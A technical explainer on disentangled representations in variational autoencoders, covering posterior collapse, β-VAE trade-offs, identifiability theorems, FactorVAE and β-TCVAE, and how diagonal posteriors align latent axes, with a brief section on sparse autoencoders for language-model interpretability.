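Posterior collapse occurs when a latent's posterior matches the prior for nearly every input. Some collapse is useful because it removes latents that aren't needed to represent the data. But if every latent collapses, the decoder outputs the same image for every input.

Lucas and colleagues used probabilistic PCA, a linear model whose exact likelihood is easy to calculate, to test whether posterior collapse comes from the KL term or from maximising only a lower bound on the likelihood, as many researchers had thought. When the assumed noise is large, real variation can be attributed to noise, and collapsed solutions are local optima of the exact likelihood too. The lower bound adds no further local optima.

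They found a similar effect in nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. With the decoder's noise variance fixed at 10, 90% of latents collapsed, compared with 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and none at 0.01. The trend was less regular on CelebA, where 3% of latents collapsed at a variance of 1 but 33% did at 0.1.

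The network can also learn the noise variance, but networks that learn nearly the same variance can differ greatly in how many latents they use. On MNIST, training from five different starting values always gave a variance between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed latents ranged from 23% to 74%.

Lucas and colleagues think a network must learn the variance to use all its latents. Wang and Ziyin reply that collapse can still happen even when the network learns the variance, and they recommend a small enough β. Their linear theory worked fairly well for nonlinear networks. For MNIST with five latents, it predicted that the latents would switch off one after another as β rose from 2.57 to 5.12, and complete collapse occurred at about β = 5.

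Sources also disagree about whether learning the noise level of the latents causes collapse. Wang and Ziyin conclude that it does not, while *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) lists it among the causes. The first conclusion seems to be about the number of encoded directions, and the second about the number of collapsed latents. Suppose there are two latents but only one direction worth encoding. If their noise is fixed and equal, the network can spread the direction over both, so neither is idle. If the network learns the noise, the loss is lower when one latent encodes the direction and the other collapses. Learning the noise therefore adds a collapsed latent without changing the number of encoded directions.

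### What stronger compression costs

On dSprites, Stühmer and colleagues selected a representative β-VAE from the better-scoring runs at each β. Between β = 1 and β = 3, the codes became more compact, with the mutual information gap rising from 0.14 to 0.47, but the reconstructions got worse, with their log-likelihood falling from −22.0 to −33.4.

Stronger compression can also remove a true factor. In a toy example, Stühmer and colleagues mixed three independent sources into two-dimensional data and started training from the correct solution. With β = 1, the three learned directions moved closer to right angles than the true ones. With β = 5, one disappeared and the other two became perpendicular. The β = 5 model lost one source and misrepresents the other two, but someone who saw only the result might call it disentangled.

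### Regularisers that leave the axes free

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and is trained to output the clean one. In the linear case, with noise of variance τ² on every input, the best network multiplies a direction of variance λ by λ/(λ + τ²). When τ² = 1, a direction with variance 4 keeps 80% of its size and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%, so low-variance directions shrink most, as they do with β. But the noise enters before the encoder, so the loss still depends only on the product of encoder and decoder, and any invertible mixing of the code leaves the loss unchanged if the decoder undoes it.

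A contractive autoencoder penalises the sum of the encoder's squared slopes, (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)². The reconstruction error counteracts this penalty only in directions where the data vary, so the code becomes insensitive to changes in other directions. Rotating the code does not change the penalty.

### Regularisers that favour particular axes

Stühmer and colleagues replaced the standard normal prior with a family of priors that have preferred directions. On dSprites at β = 2, this raised the mutual information gap from 0.28 to 0.41 and improved the reconstructions.

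But the preferred directions can be wrong. The positions in dSprites fill a square. A prior flatter than a Gaussian fits when the latents run along the square's sides. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak and long tails, fits better when the latents run along the diagonals, which makes each latent mix horizontal and vertical position.

Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2023), Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved that keeping activity non-negative and energy use low can make each neuron in a linear network respond to a single factor if the factors are independent.

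For example, suppose two independent factors, a and b, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two neurons that encode them separately each need an offset of 1 to stay non-negative, so their activities are a + 1 and b + 1. The average squared activity is 1/3 + 1 for each neuron, or 2.67 in total. If the code is rotated by 45°, the neurons encode (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. These values go as low as −√2, so each neuron needs an offset of √2. The total rises to 4.67, although the information and the size of the weights are unchanged.

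This depends on a and b reaching their extremes together. If |a| + |b| never exceeded 1, the mixed neurons would need an offset of only 0.71 and would be the more efficient pair.

**Quantisation.** Hsu and colleagues, who introduced the InfoMEC scores, let each latent take only a few values, which the network learns separately for each latent. They also use an unusually strong penalty on the weights. Suppose two factors, a and b, can each be −1, 0 or 1, and each of two latents can take three values. The rotated latent a + b would need five values, so a three-valued latent can't represent it.

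Quantisation alone still allows a code that mixes the factors. There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine combinations of factors to the nine available codes, and only 72 of them keep each factor in its own latent. The weight penalty helps because a decoder with small weights can't easily give a latent's value a different meaning in every combination.

A sparse code has few active latents for any one input. Training commonly encourages sparsity by penalising the sum of the latents' absolute values. The code (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, but rotating it by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours separate latents for factors that are rarely active at the same time.

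### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to study what large language models compute. At each word, a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more features than there are numbers in a list, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

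The input x to the sparse autoencoder is one of these lists. Unlike the autoencoders above, it has many more latents than inputs, often tens of thousands or more:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σⱼ fⱼ and keeps each column of D at length 1, so that the network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging D. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and try to describe what those texts have in common.

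The penalty favours short descriptions, which need not match the language model's features. Suppose the model has one direction for "animal" and another, at right angles, for "dog", and that every mention of a dog activates both with strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2 per mention. A single latent that points halfway between the directions reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 1.41. The "animal" latent then activates for every animal except dogs. This effect, called feature absorption, makes it wrong to interpret the latent as representing all animals.

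Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes. Larger ones contained features that smaller ones had missed, and many of their latents could be broken down further. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts related to science, Germany and fame. The number of latents therefore affects where one feature ends and another begins.

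In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to untrained language models with random weights. Automated interpretability ratings of the latents were similar to those for trained models. Some of the apparent meaning may therefore come from the text itself, and a high rating is weak evidence about what the model computes.

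*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder latents to detect known properties of a text. These classifiers sometimes beat simpler methods that use the activations directly, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement. Many latents may still match real features, but these results show that sparsity and good reconstruction are not enough to establish that they do.

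### Choosing the information first and the axes afterwards

The rotation test separates the pressures as follows. A "yes" means only that the loss favours some axes, which may not be the factors' axes.

| Pressure | What it removes | Does rotating the code change the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow layer | directions of least variance | no |
| Denoising | detail that the noise drowns out | no |
| Contractive penalty | sensitivity to directions in which the data vary little | no |
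| Larger β, standard normal prior | directions with variance below βσ² (linear case) | only through the diagonal posterior |
| Non-Gaussian prior | depends on β | yes |
| Non-negativity with an energy cost | unnecessary activity | yes |
| Quantisation | differences finer than the available values | yes |
| Sparsity | weak features and simultaneous activity | yes |

Learning a code and choosing its axes can be separate steps. Nelson and colleagues train an ordinary autoencoder and then apply linear ICA to its code. They prove that, if the decoder nearly preserves distances between neighbouring codes, separate runs give nearly the same code up to a rotation, reflection or shift. ICA can then choose the rotation if the code is sufficiently non-Gaussian. On several benchmark datasets, the resulting codes were about as disentangled as those of some of the best specialised methods, although the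 autoencoder had no KL term.

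## Why statistical independence cannot by itself pick out the factors

A popular explanation of why VAEs disentangle relies on statistical independence. It has four steps:

1. The true factors vary independently of one another.
2. The prior treats the latents as independent.
3. The KL term pushes the codes, pooled over the whole dataset, towards the prior, so the latents become independent too.
4. Independent latents must be the true factors.

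Kim and Mnih argue along these lines in *Disentangling by Factorising*, but they add that independence is necessary but not sufficient. Their example is a code of pure noise, whose latents are independent but contain no information about the image. A more serious problem with step 4 is that a code can have independent latents, keep all the information, and still mix every factor.

### Rotating Gaussian latents

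Let s₁ and s₂ be independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and let g be a decoder that turns them into an image. Now rotate them by 45°:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, z₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

The density of the original pair (s₁, s₂) is (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves this distance, so the rotated pair (z₁, z₂) has the same density, and z₁ and z₂ are also independent standard normals.

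As with the rotated code for faces, a new decoder can rotate the latents back and then apply g, so the likelihood p(x|z) of each image is unchanged. The probability the model assigns to an image, ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, is therefore also unchanged.

Raising s₁ alone now raises z₁ and lowers z₂, so both latents mix the factors. But the two models have the same prior and predict the same data, so we could not tell them apart with any amount of data. The bound that a VAE maximises can still differ between them because the encoder's posterior is diagonal, but that difference has nothing to do with independence.

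### Nonlinear mixing

When the factors are non-Gaussian, a rotation that mixes them no longer keeps them independent. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) describes this theorem as the basis of linear ICA. In the ICA example of two sources that fill a square, a 45° rotation makes the latents dependent, because when one is at its extreme, the other must be close to zero.

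A neural decoder can undo much more than a rotation, though. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) use this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* to extend the argument to any independent factors with a density. Suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an image has the values (0.9, 0.5).

1. Replace each value with the point on a standard normal distribution that has the same percentile. This gives (1.28, 0).
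2. Rotate by 45°, which gives (0.91, −0.91).
3. Convert back to percentiles, which gives (0.82, 0.18).

Changing only the first factor, from 0.9 to 0.1, changes both new latents, from (0.82, 0.18) to (0.18, 0.82). Each step is invertible, so a decoder can recover the original factors. The new latents are again independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The general theorem is that, for two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible maps leave the factors' joint distribution unchanged but make every new latent depend on every factor almost everywhere. So if a method finds a code that matches the factors of one model, the same code completely mixes the factors of another model of the same data. The method uses only the data, so it cannot determine which model is the true one.

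Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the result has a long history. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), Georges Darmois published a construction in 1952 that showed that nonlinear ICA is impossible without further assumptions. For example, suppose that height and weight are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, and that someone is at the 90th percentile for height and the 50th for weight.

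- One code records the height percentile, and then the weight percentile among people of the same height. It gives (0.90, 0.17).
- Another code records the weight percentile, and then the height percentile among people of the same weight. It gives (0.50, 0.95).

In each code, the second number is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first number is, so the two are independent. Each code also determines the person's height and weight. A code could also start with body mass index, or with any other smooth function of height and weight that leaves enough information to recover both. Almost any quantity can therefore serve as an "independent component" of the data.

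Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved the corresponding result for any number of variables in 1999. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes their method as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time. Their method takes the variables in order and replaces each with its percentile among cases that share the values of all the earlier ones. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) concludes that, with nonlinear mixing, finding independent components is a different problem from finding the true sources.

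### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem applies when every decoder is equally acceptable. Real training methods favour some decoders over others, and the data may have structure that makes these preferences useful. Locatello and colleagues make this point and conclude that disentanglement needs assumptions about both the model, so that training selects a particular solution, and the data, so that this solution matches the true factors.

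Restricting the decoder can remove some of the alternatives. For example, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) reports that requiring the columns of the decoder Jacobian to be orthogonal excludes the codes that Darmois's construction produces.

The theorem also doesn't show how much the competing models differ in a more restricted setting. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) measures this difference for models of yes/no answers, such as a test in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a weighted sum of a student's abilities. If the distribution of abilities is unknown, almost any set of weights has close alternatives that predict exactly the same answers. But as the number of questions p grows, the largest possible difference between the competing models shrinks faster than any power of 1/p.

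But Cui and Xu measure the difference only up to a rotation of the latents, so more questions determine the space of abilities but not which axis is, say, verbal ability. Cui and Xu refer readers to separate methods that choose the axes by looking for a simple pattern of weights.

### The three parts of the KL term

Despite these results, total correlation became the leading explanation for the success of the β-VAE. It measures how far the latents are from independent, and it forms part of the KL term. To see this, let q(z) be the distribution of codes pooled over all images, and let q(zⱼ) be the pooled distribution of latent j. For any image and code,

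log [q(z|x)/p(z)] = log [q(z|x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + log [∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)/p(z)].

The added terms cancel, so this is always true. If the prior treats the latents as independent, averaging over images and codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The first term is the mutual information between images and codes, the second is the total correlation, and the third measures how far each latent's overall distribution is from its prior. β multiplies all three. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) claimed that the β-VAE works because of the second term.

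A small example shows what this term does when step 1 of the popular explanation is false. Suppose two latents encode two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.6. Each latent has a total variance of 1, of which 0.1 is noise, and for simplicity the noisy codes also have a correlation of 0.6. The faithful code keeps the factors separate. The mixed code rotates them by 45° and then rescales both latents to a variance of 1.

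| Part of the KL term (nats) | Faithful code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Total correlation | 0.22 | 0 |
| Per-latent KL | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.30 | 2.08 |
| Sum with total correlation multiplied by 4 | 2.97 | 2.08 |

Both codes allow the same reconstructions. The KL term of an ordinary VAE is already lower for the mixed code, and a heavier penalty on total correlation widens the gap. If the factors were independent, both codes would have zero total correlation, so the penalty would not favour either.

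### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Kim and Mnih wanted latents that were more independent without the loss of information that a large β causes. Their method, FactorVAE, adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE loss. Calculating this term exactly would require the whole dataset at every step, so Kim and Mnih estimate it with a second network:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw one code for each.
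2. Shuffle the values of each latent separately among the images. Each latent keeps the same values, but the dependence between latents disappears.
3. Train the second network, a classifier called the discriminator, to tell real codes from shuffled ones. Let D(z) be the probability it assigns to "real".
4. Average log [D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over the real codes. This estimates the total correlation.

If the latents are independent, shuffling makes no difference. The discriminator can then only guess, so D(z) is ½ and the estimate is zero.

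Chen and colleagues independently developed the β-TCVAE, which multiplies the total correlation by β and leaves the other two parts of the KL term unchanged. Its objective is therefore the same as FactorVAE's with γ = β − 1. It estimates the density of the pooled codes from the current batch. This estimate is biased, but it removes the need for a discriminator.

Both methods improved on the β-VAE in their inventors' tests. Kim and Mnih report better disentanglement at the same reconstruction quality. They used a new score because a model could ignore an entire factor without lowering its 2017 β-VAE score. One β-VAE ignored rotation in dSprites and still scored 100%, because the score's classifier could identify rotation by elimination whenever none of the encoded factors had stayed fixed.

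On dSprites and a set of rendered faces, the β-TCVAE achieved higher mutual information gaps than the β-VAE, and its advantage was clearest at high β. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on mutual information, the results did not change significantly, which suggests that extra compression did not cause the improvement.

The gains look smaller in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026). Over ten training runs on dSprites, the average mutual information gap was 0.11 for the β-VAE, 0.16 for FactorVAE and 0.18 for the β-TCVAE, with a spread of about 0.07 for each. On 3D Shapes, the averages were 0.23, 0.30 and 0.29, in the same order, with larger spreads.

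None of these comparisons shows that independence is enough to pick out the factors. The β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE all have a diagonal posterior, which is another possible cause of disentanglement, and the experiments vary the pressure towards independence without removing it.

### The large comparison of 2018

After proving their theorem, Locatello and colleagues ran an experiment that was unusually large for its time, training more than 12,000 models with six methods, six penalty strengths for each method, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. All the models had the same architecture and ten latents.

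The methods were the β-VAE, a version of it whose capacity target rises gradually, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE and two forms of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between latents. The datasets were dSprites, three harder variants of it, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB.

The first finding concerns step 3 of the popular explanation. A VAE's decoder receives noisy codes, but researchers usually take the posterior means as the representation. Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of the noisy codes but increased that of the means. The exception was the form of DIP-VAE that directly penalises correlations between the means.

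Noise can hide a strong correlation. Suppose two latents have means with a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and each latent has independent noise with a variance of 0.9. The correlation between the noisy codes is only 0.09. If everything is Gaussian, the total correlation is 0.004 nats for the noisy codes and 0.83 nats for the means.

No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the seed and the penalty strength matter more than the method. That is true of the two combined, but penalty strength added only 22 percentage points, less than the method explained. They also fixed the range of strengths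 in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

This variation would matter less if researchers could recognise a good run without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, KL divergence, the training objective or total correlation predicted the disentanglement scores, and found no clear pattern.

They also chose the method and penalty strength on a dataset with known factors and then used them elsewhere. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model when both used a new seed.

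| Score used to judge the result | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score as for the choice | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give slightly more than 50%, because ties counted as successes. Carrying a setting over to a new dataset therefore helped only a little, and reaching the 80.7% requires labels for the dataset one wants to disentangle. Good settings transferred reliably only between dSprites and its coloured variant.

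The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, added MPI3D and brought the total to more than 14,000 models. The corresponding percentages ranged from 52.7% to 81.9%. The paper also shows that the choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Of two models with similar traversals, the first had the higher mutual information gap (0.66 against 0.33), but the second had the higher DCI disentanglement score (0.94 against 0.77). For choosing settings, the paper points to a later method that looks for stable results across runs.

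The experiment is consistent with the theorem, since the training objective did not reliably determine the axes. But some settings produced good alignment far more often than if the axes were arbitrary, so something other than independence must make good alignment more likely.

### The argument from normalising flows

If independence aligned the axes, other models trained to have independent latents should disentangle too. Simon and colleagues test this with normalising flows. A normalising flow is an invertible network h that turns an input x into a code z = h(x) with the same number of dimensions. It has no separate decoder because running h backwards reconstructs the input exactly.

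Training maximises the exact log-probability of the data:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂h/∂x)|,

where p(z) is usually a standard normal distribution. The determinant accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. Because an invertible map leaves KL divergences unchanged, the gap between the model and the true data distribution equals KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). The average loss is therefore

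a constant + total correlation + per-latent KL,

where the constant depends only on the data. These are two of the three parts of a VAE's KL term. The missing part is the mutual information. A flow doesn't have to trade independence against reconstruction, so it can make its latents as independent as its architecture allows.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 flows on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors, running each configuration 30 times. Half of the flows were trained with an added penalty that pushed the columns of the Jacobian from code to data towards being orthogonal. The flows without the penalty fitted the data just as well but consistently failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was much better and often nearly perfect. It was about as good when the factors were dependent and the flow learned a prior that allowed for this, so independence isn't always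 necessary either.

This is good evidence against step 4, because it shows that ordinary training doesn't find the right axes when independence doesn't determine them. The penalty's success is less surprising, since the synthetic data came from functions with orthogonal Jacobian columns. For real images, Simon and colleagues cite earlier work for their claim that standard flows do not disentangle, rather than testing it themselves.

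The comparison also doesn't establish which feature of a VAE aligns its axes. A flow has a different architecture, with no bottleneck, no noise in its codes and no penalty on mutual information, and any of these differences could explain its different behavior. To isolate one of them, Simon and colleagues replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a more flexible one, and the model's disentanglement scores fell.

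## How a diagonal posterior lines up the latent axes

Rotating a VAE's code changes neither the prior nor what the decoder can reconstruct. But the best noise for the rotated decoder may be correlated between latents, which a diagonal posterior can't represent. This mismatch raises the loss more for some rotations than for others.

### The linear case

In a linear model, we can calculate the cost exactly. Suppose the data vary along two perpendicular directions, with variances 4 and 1. The decoder computes Wz and assumes noise of variance σ². The decoders with the highest likelihood are

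W = U(Λ − σ²I)^½ R.

The columns of U are the two directions, Λ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, I is the identity matrix and R is any rotation. Every R gives the same likelihood.

The gap between the log-likelihood and the bound that a VAE maximises is the KL divergence between the encoder's posterior and the true posterior, which is the distribution over codes that the prior and the decoder imply for a given input. In the linear model the true posterior is Gaussian. Since WᵀW = RᵀΛR − σ²I, its precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance matrix) is

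I + WᵀW/σ² = RᵀΛR/σ².

Without a rotation, this matrix has 4/σ² and 1/σ² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A diagonal encoder can match it exactly, so the gap is zero. After a 45° rotation, both diagonal entries are 2.5/σ² and both off-diagonal entries are 1.5/σ², which means that the latents have a correlation of −0.6 for any single input. The closest diagonal Gaussian keeps the diagonal entries and drops the others, leaving a gap of

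½ log[(2.5 × 2.5)/(4 × 1)] = 0.22 nats per data point.

For variances λ₁ and λ₂ and a rotation by an angle θ, the gap is

½ log[1 + (λ₁ − λ₂)² sin²(2θ)/(4λ₁λ₂)].

It rises steadily from zero at 0° to its maximum at 45°, then falls back to zero at 90°, where the latents have merely swapped places. The earlier rate calculation, which gave each latent one principal direction, relies on this result.

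β multiplies the cost. Dividing the β-VAE loss by β gives the loss of an ordinary VAE with noise variance βσ². The noise variance cancels out of the gap, so the 45° rotation still costs 0.22 nats in the divided loss and β × 0.22 in the original one. At β = 4 that is 0.89 nats, as long as both variances stay above the threshold βσ².

If the two variances are equal, Λ is a multiple of the identity matrix and RᵀΛR is the same for every R, so no rotation is penalized. Rolínek and colleagues tested this with linear β-VAEs on points that fill a square, and then stretched one side of the square. Their disentanglement score is a variant of the mutual information gap. The third column below gives the values we get by applying the formula above to their data.

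| Ratio of the sides | Ratio of the variances | Cost of a 45° rotation (nats, before multiplying by β) | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.017 | 0.76 ± 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.080 | 0.98 ± 0.06 |

On the square, four training runs produced four different rotations. Stretching the square modestly was enough to fix the orientation of the axes in almost every run. The horizontal and vertical positions in dSprites are close to the square case, so the linear calculation doesn't explain why β-VAEs usually separate them.

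### Nonlinear decoders with little noise

A nonlinear decoder is approximately linear over a small region, so a similar argument applies around each code if the noise is small. Rolínek and colleagues were the first to work this out in detail. In the disc example, the Jacobian's columns are (3, 0) for "shift" and (0, 1) for "grow".

1. Noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂² adds about ‖c₁‖²σ₁² + ‖c₂‖²σ₂² to the squared error, where c₁ and c₂ are the columns. There is no cross term because the noise in the two latents is uncorrelated.
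2. When the variances are small, the KL term depends on them only through their product. Suppose the network can afford a product of 0.0001.
3. With the original axes, the error is 9σ₁² + σ₂². The best choice is σ₁² = 0.0033 and σ₂² = 0.03, which gives 0.06.
4. With the axes rotated by 45°, both columns have a squared length of 5. The best choice is then 0.01 for each latent, which gives 0.10.

The original axes are better because they let the network match each latent's noise to its effect on the image. Shifting the disc changes the image more than growing it does, so "shift" gets less noise than "grow". After the rotation, both latents affect the image equally, so the network gains nothing by giving them different amounts of noise.

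The lowest achievable error depends on the product of the column lengths. This product is at least the area of the parallelogram the columns span, and it equals that area only if the columns are orthogonal. Rotating the latents doesn't change the area, so the best rotation is one that makes the columns orthogonal.

Rolínek and colleagues prove a version of this for whole datasets. They assume that every latent is either active, with little noise, or so noisy that the decoder ignores it. They replace the decoder with its linear approximation at each code. Then they hold the noise-free reconstruction and the total KL fixed, and minimise the sum over images of the logarithm of the error caused by the noise. At every minimum, the decoder's Jacobian at each code has orthogonal columns.

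The first assumption held up well in the paper's experiments, where the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the true one for at least the last 90% of training. In the proof, however, the rotation is chosen separately for each image. A real decoder is a single smooth function, and the proof does not show that one such function can have all of these rotations.

Kumar and Poole (2020) generalised the argument and showed that the choice of prior and posterior can rule out rotations. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, object that this work assumes low noise without justifying how the encoder relates to the decoder. They instead derive the relation from the loss. As the decoder's noise variance σ² goes to zero, they argue, the best encoder's mean approaches the exact inverse of the decoder, and the VAE's bound approaches

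log p(x) − [Σⱼ log ‖cⱼ‖ − log |det J|].

The bracket compares the product of the column lengths with the volume they span. It is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. For the rotated disc decoder, it is log(5/3) = 0.51 nats. For the linear model with variances 4 and 1, a 45° rotation gives 0.22 nats in the low-noise limit, which matches the exact calculation.

This result requires an invertible decoder with as many latents as outputs, which image models don't have. It also requires an encoder flexible enough to find the best mean and variances for every input. For a β-VAE, βσ² has to be small, and Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether β-VAEs meet this condition in practice.

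In a test of the formula, the decoder was fixed with non-orthogonal columns and only the encoder was trained. As the noise variance fell from 0.1 to 0.00001, the bound approached the formula's value and stayed below the log-likelihood.

They also trained an ordinary VAE on images of sprites that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In the best run, the correlations between latents and factors ranged from 0.93 to 0.996. This was a favourable test, since they left out shape and rotation and used Beta distributions for both the prior and the true factors. Beta distributions are not rotationally symmetric, so the prior may have helped to align the axes.

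Allen argues that the proof of the formula is invalid. He says one step assumes that |‖a‖² − ‖b‖²| is at most ‖a − b‖², which fails for a = 2 and b = 1, where the two sides are 3 and 1. Another assumes that ‖a − b‖² is at most ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², which fails for a = 1 and b = −1. Doubling the right-hand side would fix the second inequality, but no constant factor would fix the first. He also objects that the proof drops a term for the decoder's curvature. The formula could still be true, and the simulations agree with it.

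### Allen's identity

Allen starts from a condition that does not require low noise. Let d(z) be the decoder's output and let the posterior be Gaussian with covariance Σ. With respect to Σ, the objective is highest when

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH].

E is the average over codes drawn from the posterior for x. Entry (i, j) of JᵀJ is the dot product of columns i and j of the Jacobian, so JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the columns are orthogonal. H contains the decoder's second derivatives, and (x − d(z))ᵀH weights each pixel's second derivatives by the reconstruction error at that pixel. For a linear decoder, H is zero, so with β = 1 the formula reduces to the precision matrix from the linear case.

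The identity shows how steepness and β set the noise. For the disc decoder with columns (3, 0) and (0, 1), ignoring its curvature and setting βσ² = 0.1, the precisions are 1 + 9/0.1 = 91 and 1 + 1/0.1 = 11, so the noise has standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.30. Quadrupling β with the same decoder raises them to 0.21 and 0.53.

The identity holds in full only when the encoder can choose any covariance. An encoder limited to diagonal covariances can adjust only the variances, so at its optimum only the diagonal entries of the two sides have to match. In the 45° linear example, the diagonal entries on both sides are 2.5/σ², but the off-diagonal entries on the right are still 1.5/σ². The identity therefore does not force the decoder's derivatives to be diagonal, even though Σ is. Training favors alignment because rotating the decoder back lowers the loss by 0.22 nats.

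### Allen's two conditions

Allen also defines disentanglement in terms of the distribution of the decoder's noise-free outputs d(z) when z is drawn from the prior. Changing one latent while holding the others fixed traces a curve through image space, and distance along the curve serves as a coordinate. He calls the distribution disentangled if its density is a product of one-dimensional densities, one for each latent's curve, and the coordinates along the curves are independent.

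He proves that this holds if and only if the decoder meets two conditions almost everywhere:

- C1: the right singular vectors of the Jacobian point along the latent axes, which makes its columns orthogonal.
- C2: each singular value depends only on its own latent, so ∂sᵢ/∂zⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

The proof rests on how a decoder stretches space. Stretching a region spreads the same probability over a larger volume, so the density of an image is the density of its code divided by the stretch factor. The stretch factor is the product of the singular values, which gives

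density at d(z) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ(zᵢ)/sᵢ(z).

Under C1, the i-th term is the density along the curve that latent i traces. C2 means this term does not change when another latent moves, so the terms are independent. Conversely, if the density is a product of one-dimensional densities, the stretch factor equals the product of the column lengths. This requires the columns to be orthogonal, and independence then gives C2.

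C2 makes this definition stricter than the one-to-one sense of "disentangled". Suppose a decoder draws a white disc with slightly blurred edges, and one latent controls its horizontal position and another its radius. Moving the disc changes only the pixels near its edge, and a larger disc has a longer edge. If the radius doubles, the same small shift changes the image √2 times as much. The singular value for position therefore depends on the radius, which violates C2 even though each latent controls exactly one property.

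### Diagonal on average and diagonal at every point

Even an exactly diagonal average would not guarantee C1, because off-diagonal entries can cancel. If the dot product of two columns is 0.5 over half of the posterior and −0.5 over the other half, its average is zero even though the columns are never orthogonal. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ can also cancel with those of the curvature term. Allen proves that if both terms are diagonal at every point near a code, the VAE satisfies C1 there, and C2 to a first approximation. Training does not guarantee this condition, and it does not constrain regions of the latent space that no posterior covers.

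He suggests that this gap may explain why disentanglement varies so much between runs. By the same reasoning, β does more than multiply the penalty for misalignment. A larger β also widens the posteriors, so the decoder has to be diagonal on average over many overlapping regions, and errors are less able to cancel.

If high β aligns the axes and low β sharpens the reconstructions, starting high and finishing low should help. Allen tried this on dSprites. A constant β of 1 gave well-disentangled codes but blurry images, and a constant β of 0.001 gave sharp images but mixed codes. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave sharp images and well-disentangled codes. The evidence is example images and charts of mutual information.

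### Removing the diagonal posterior

If the diagonal posterior aligns the axes, replacing it with one that allows correlations should make the codes less disentangled. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by giving the encoder a full covariance matrix, which makes the VAE's bound the same for every rotation of the latent space. They measured how far the Jacobian's right singular vectors were from the latent axes, with zero meaning perfect alignment.

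On dSprites, this distance was 0.76 for the β-VAE, 1.08 for the ordinary VAE and 1.73 for the β-VAE with a full covariance matrix. A random decoder scored 1.86, so the full-covariance model was almost as misaligned as chance. Across repeated runs of the same β-VAE, better-aligned runs tended to have higher disentanglement scores. Alignment was much weaker on MNIST, where the distance was 1.59 for the ordinary VAE and 2.11 for a random decoder.

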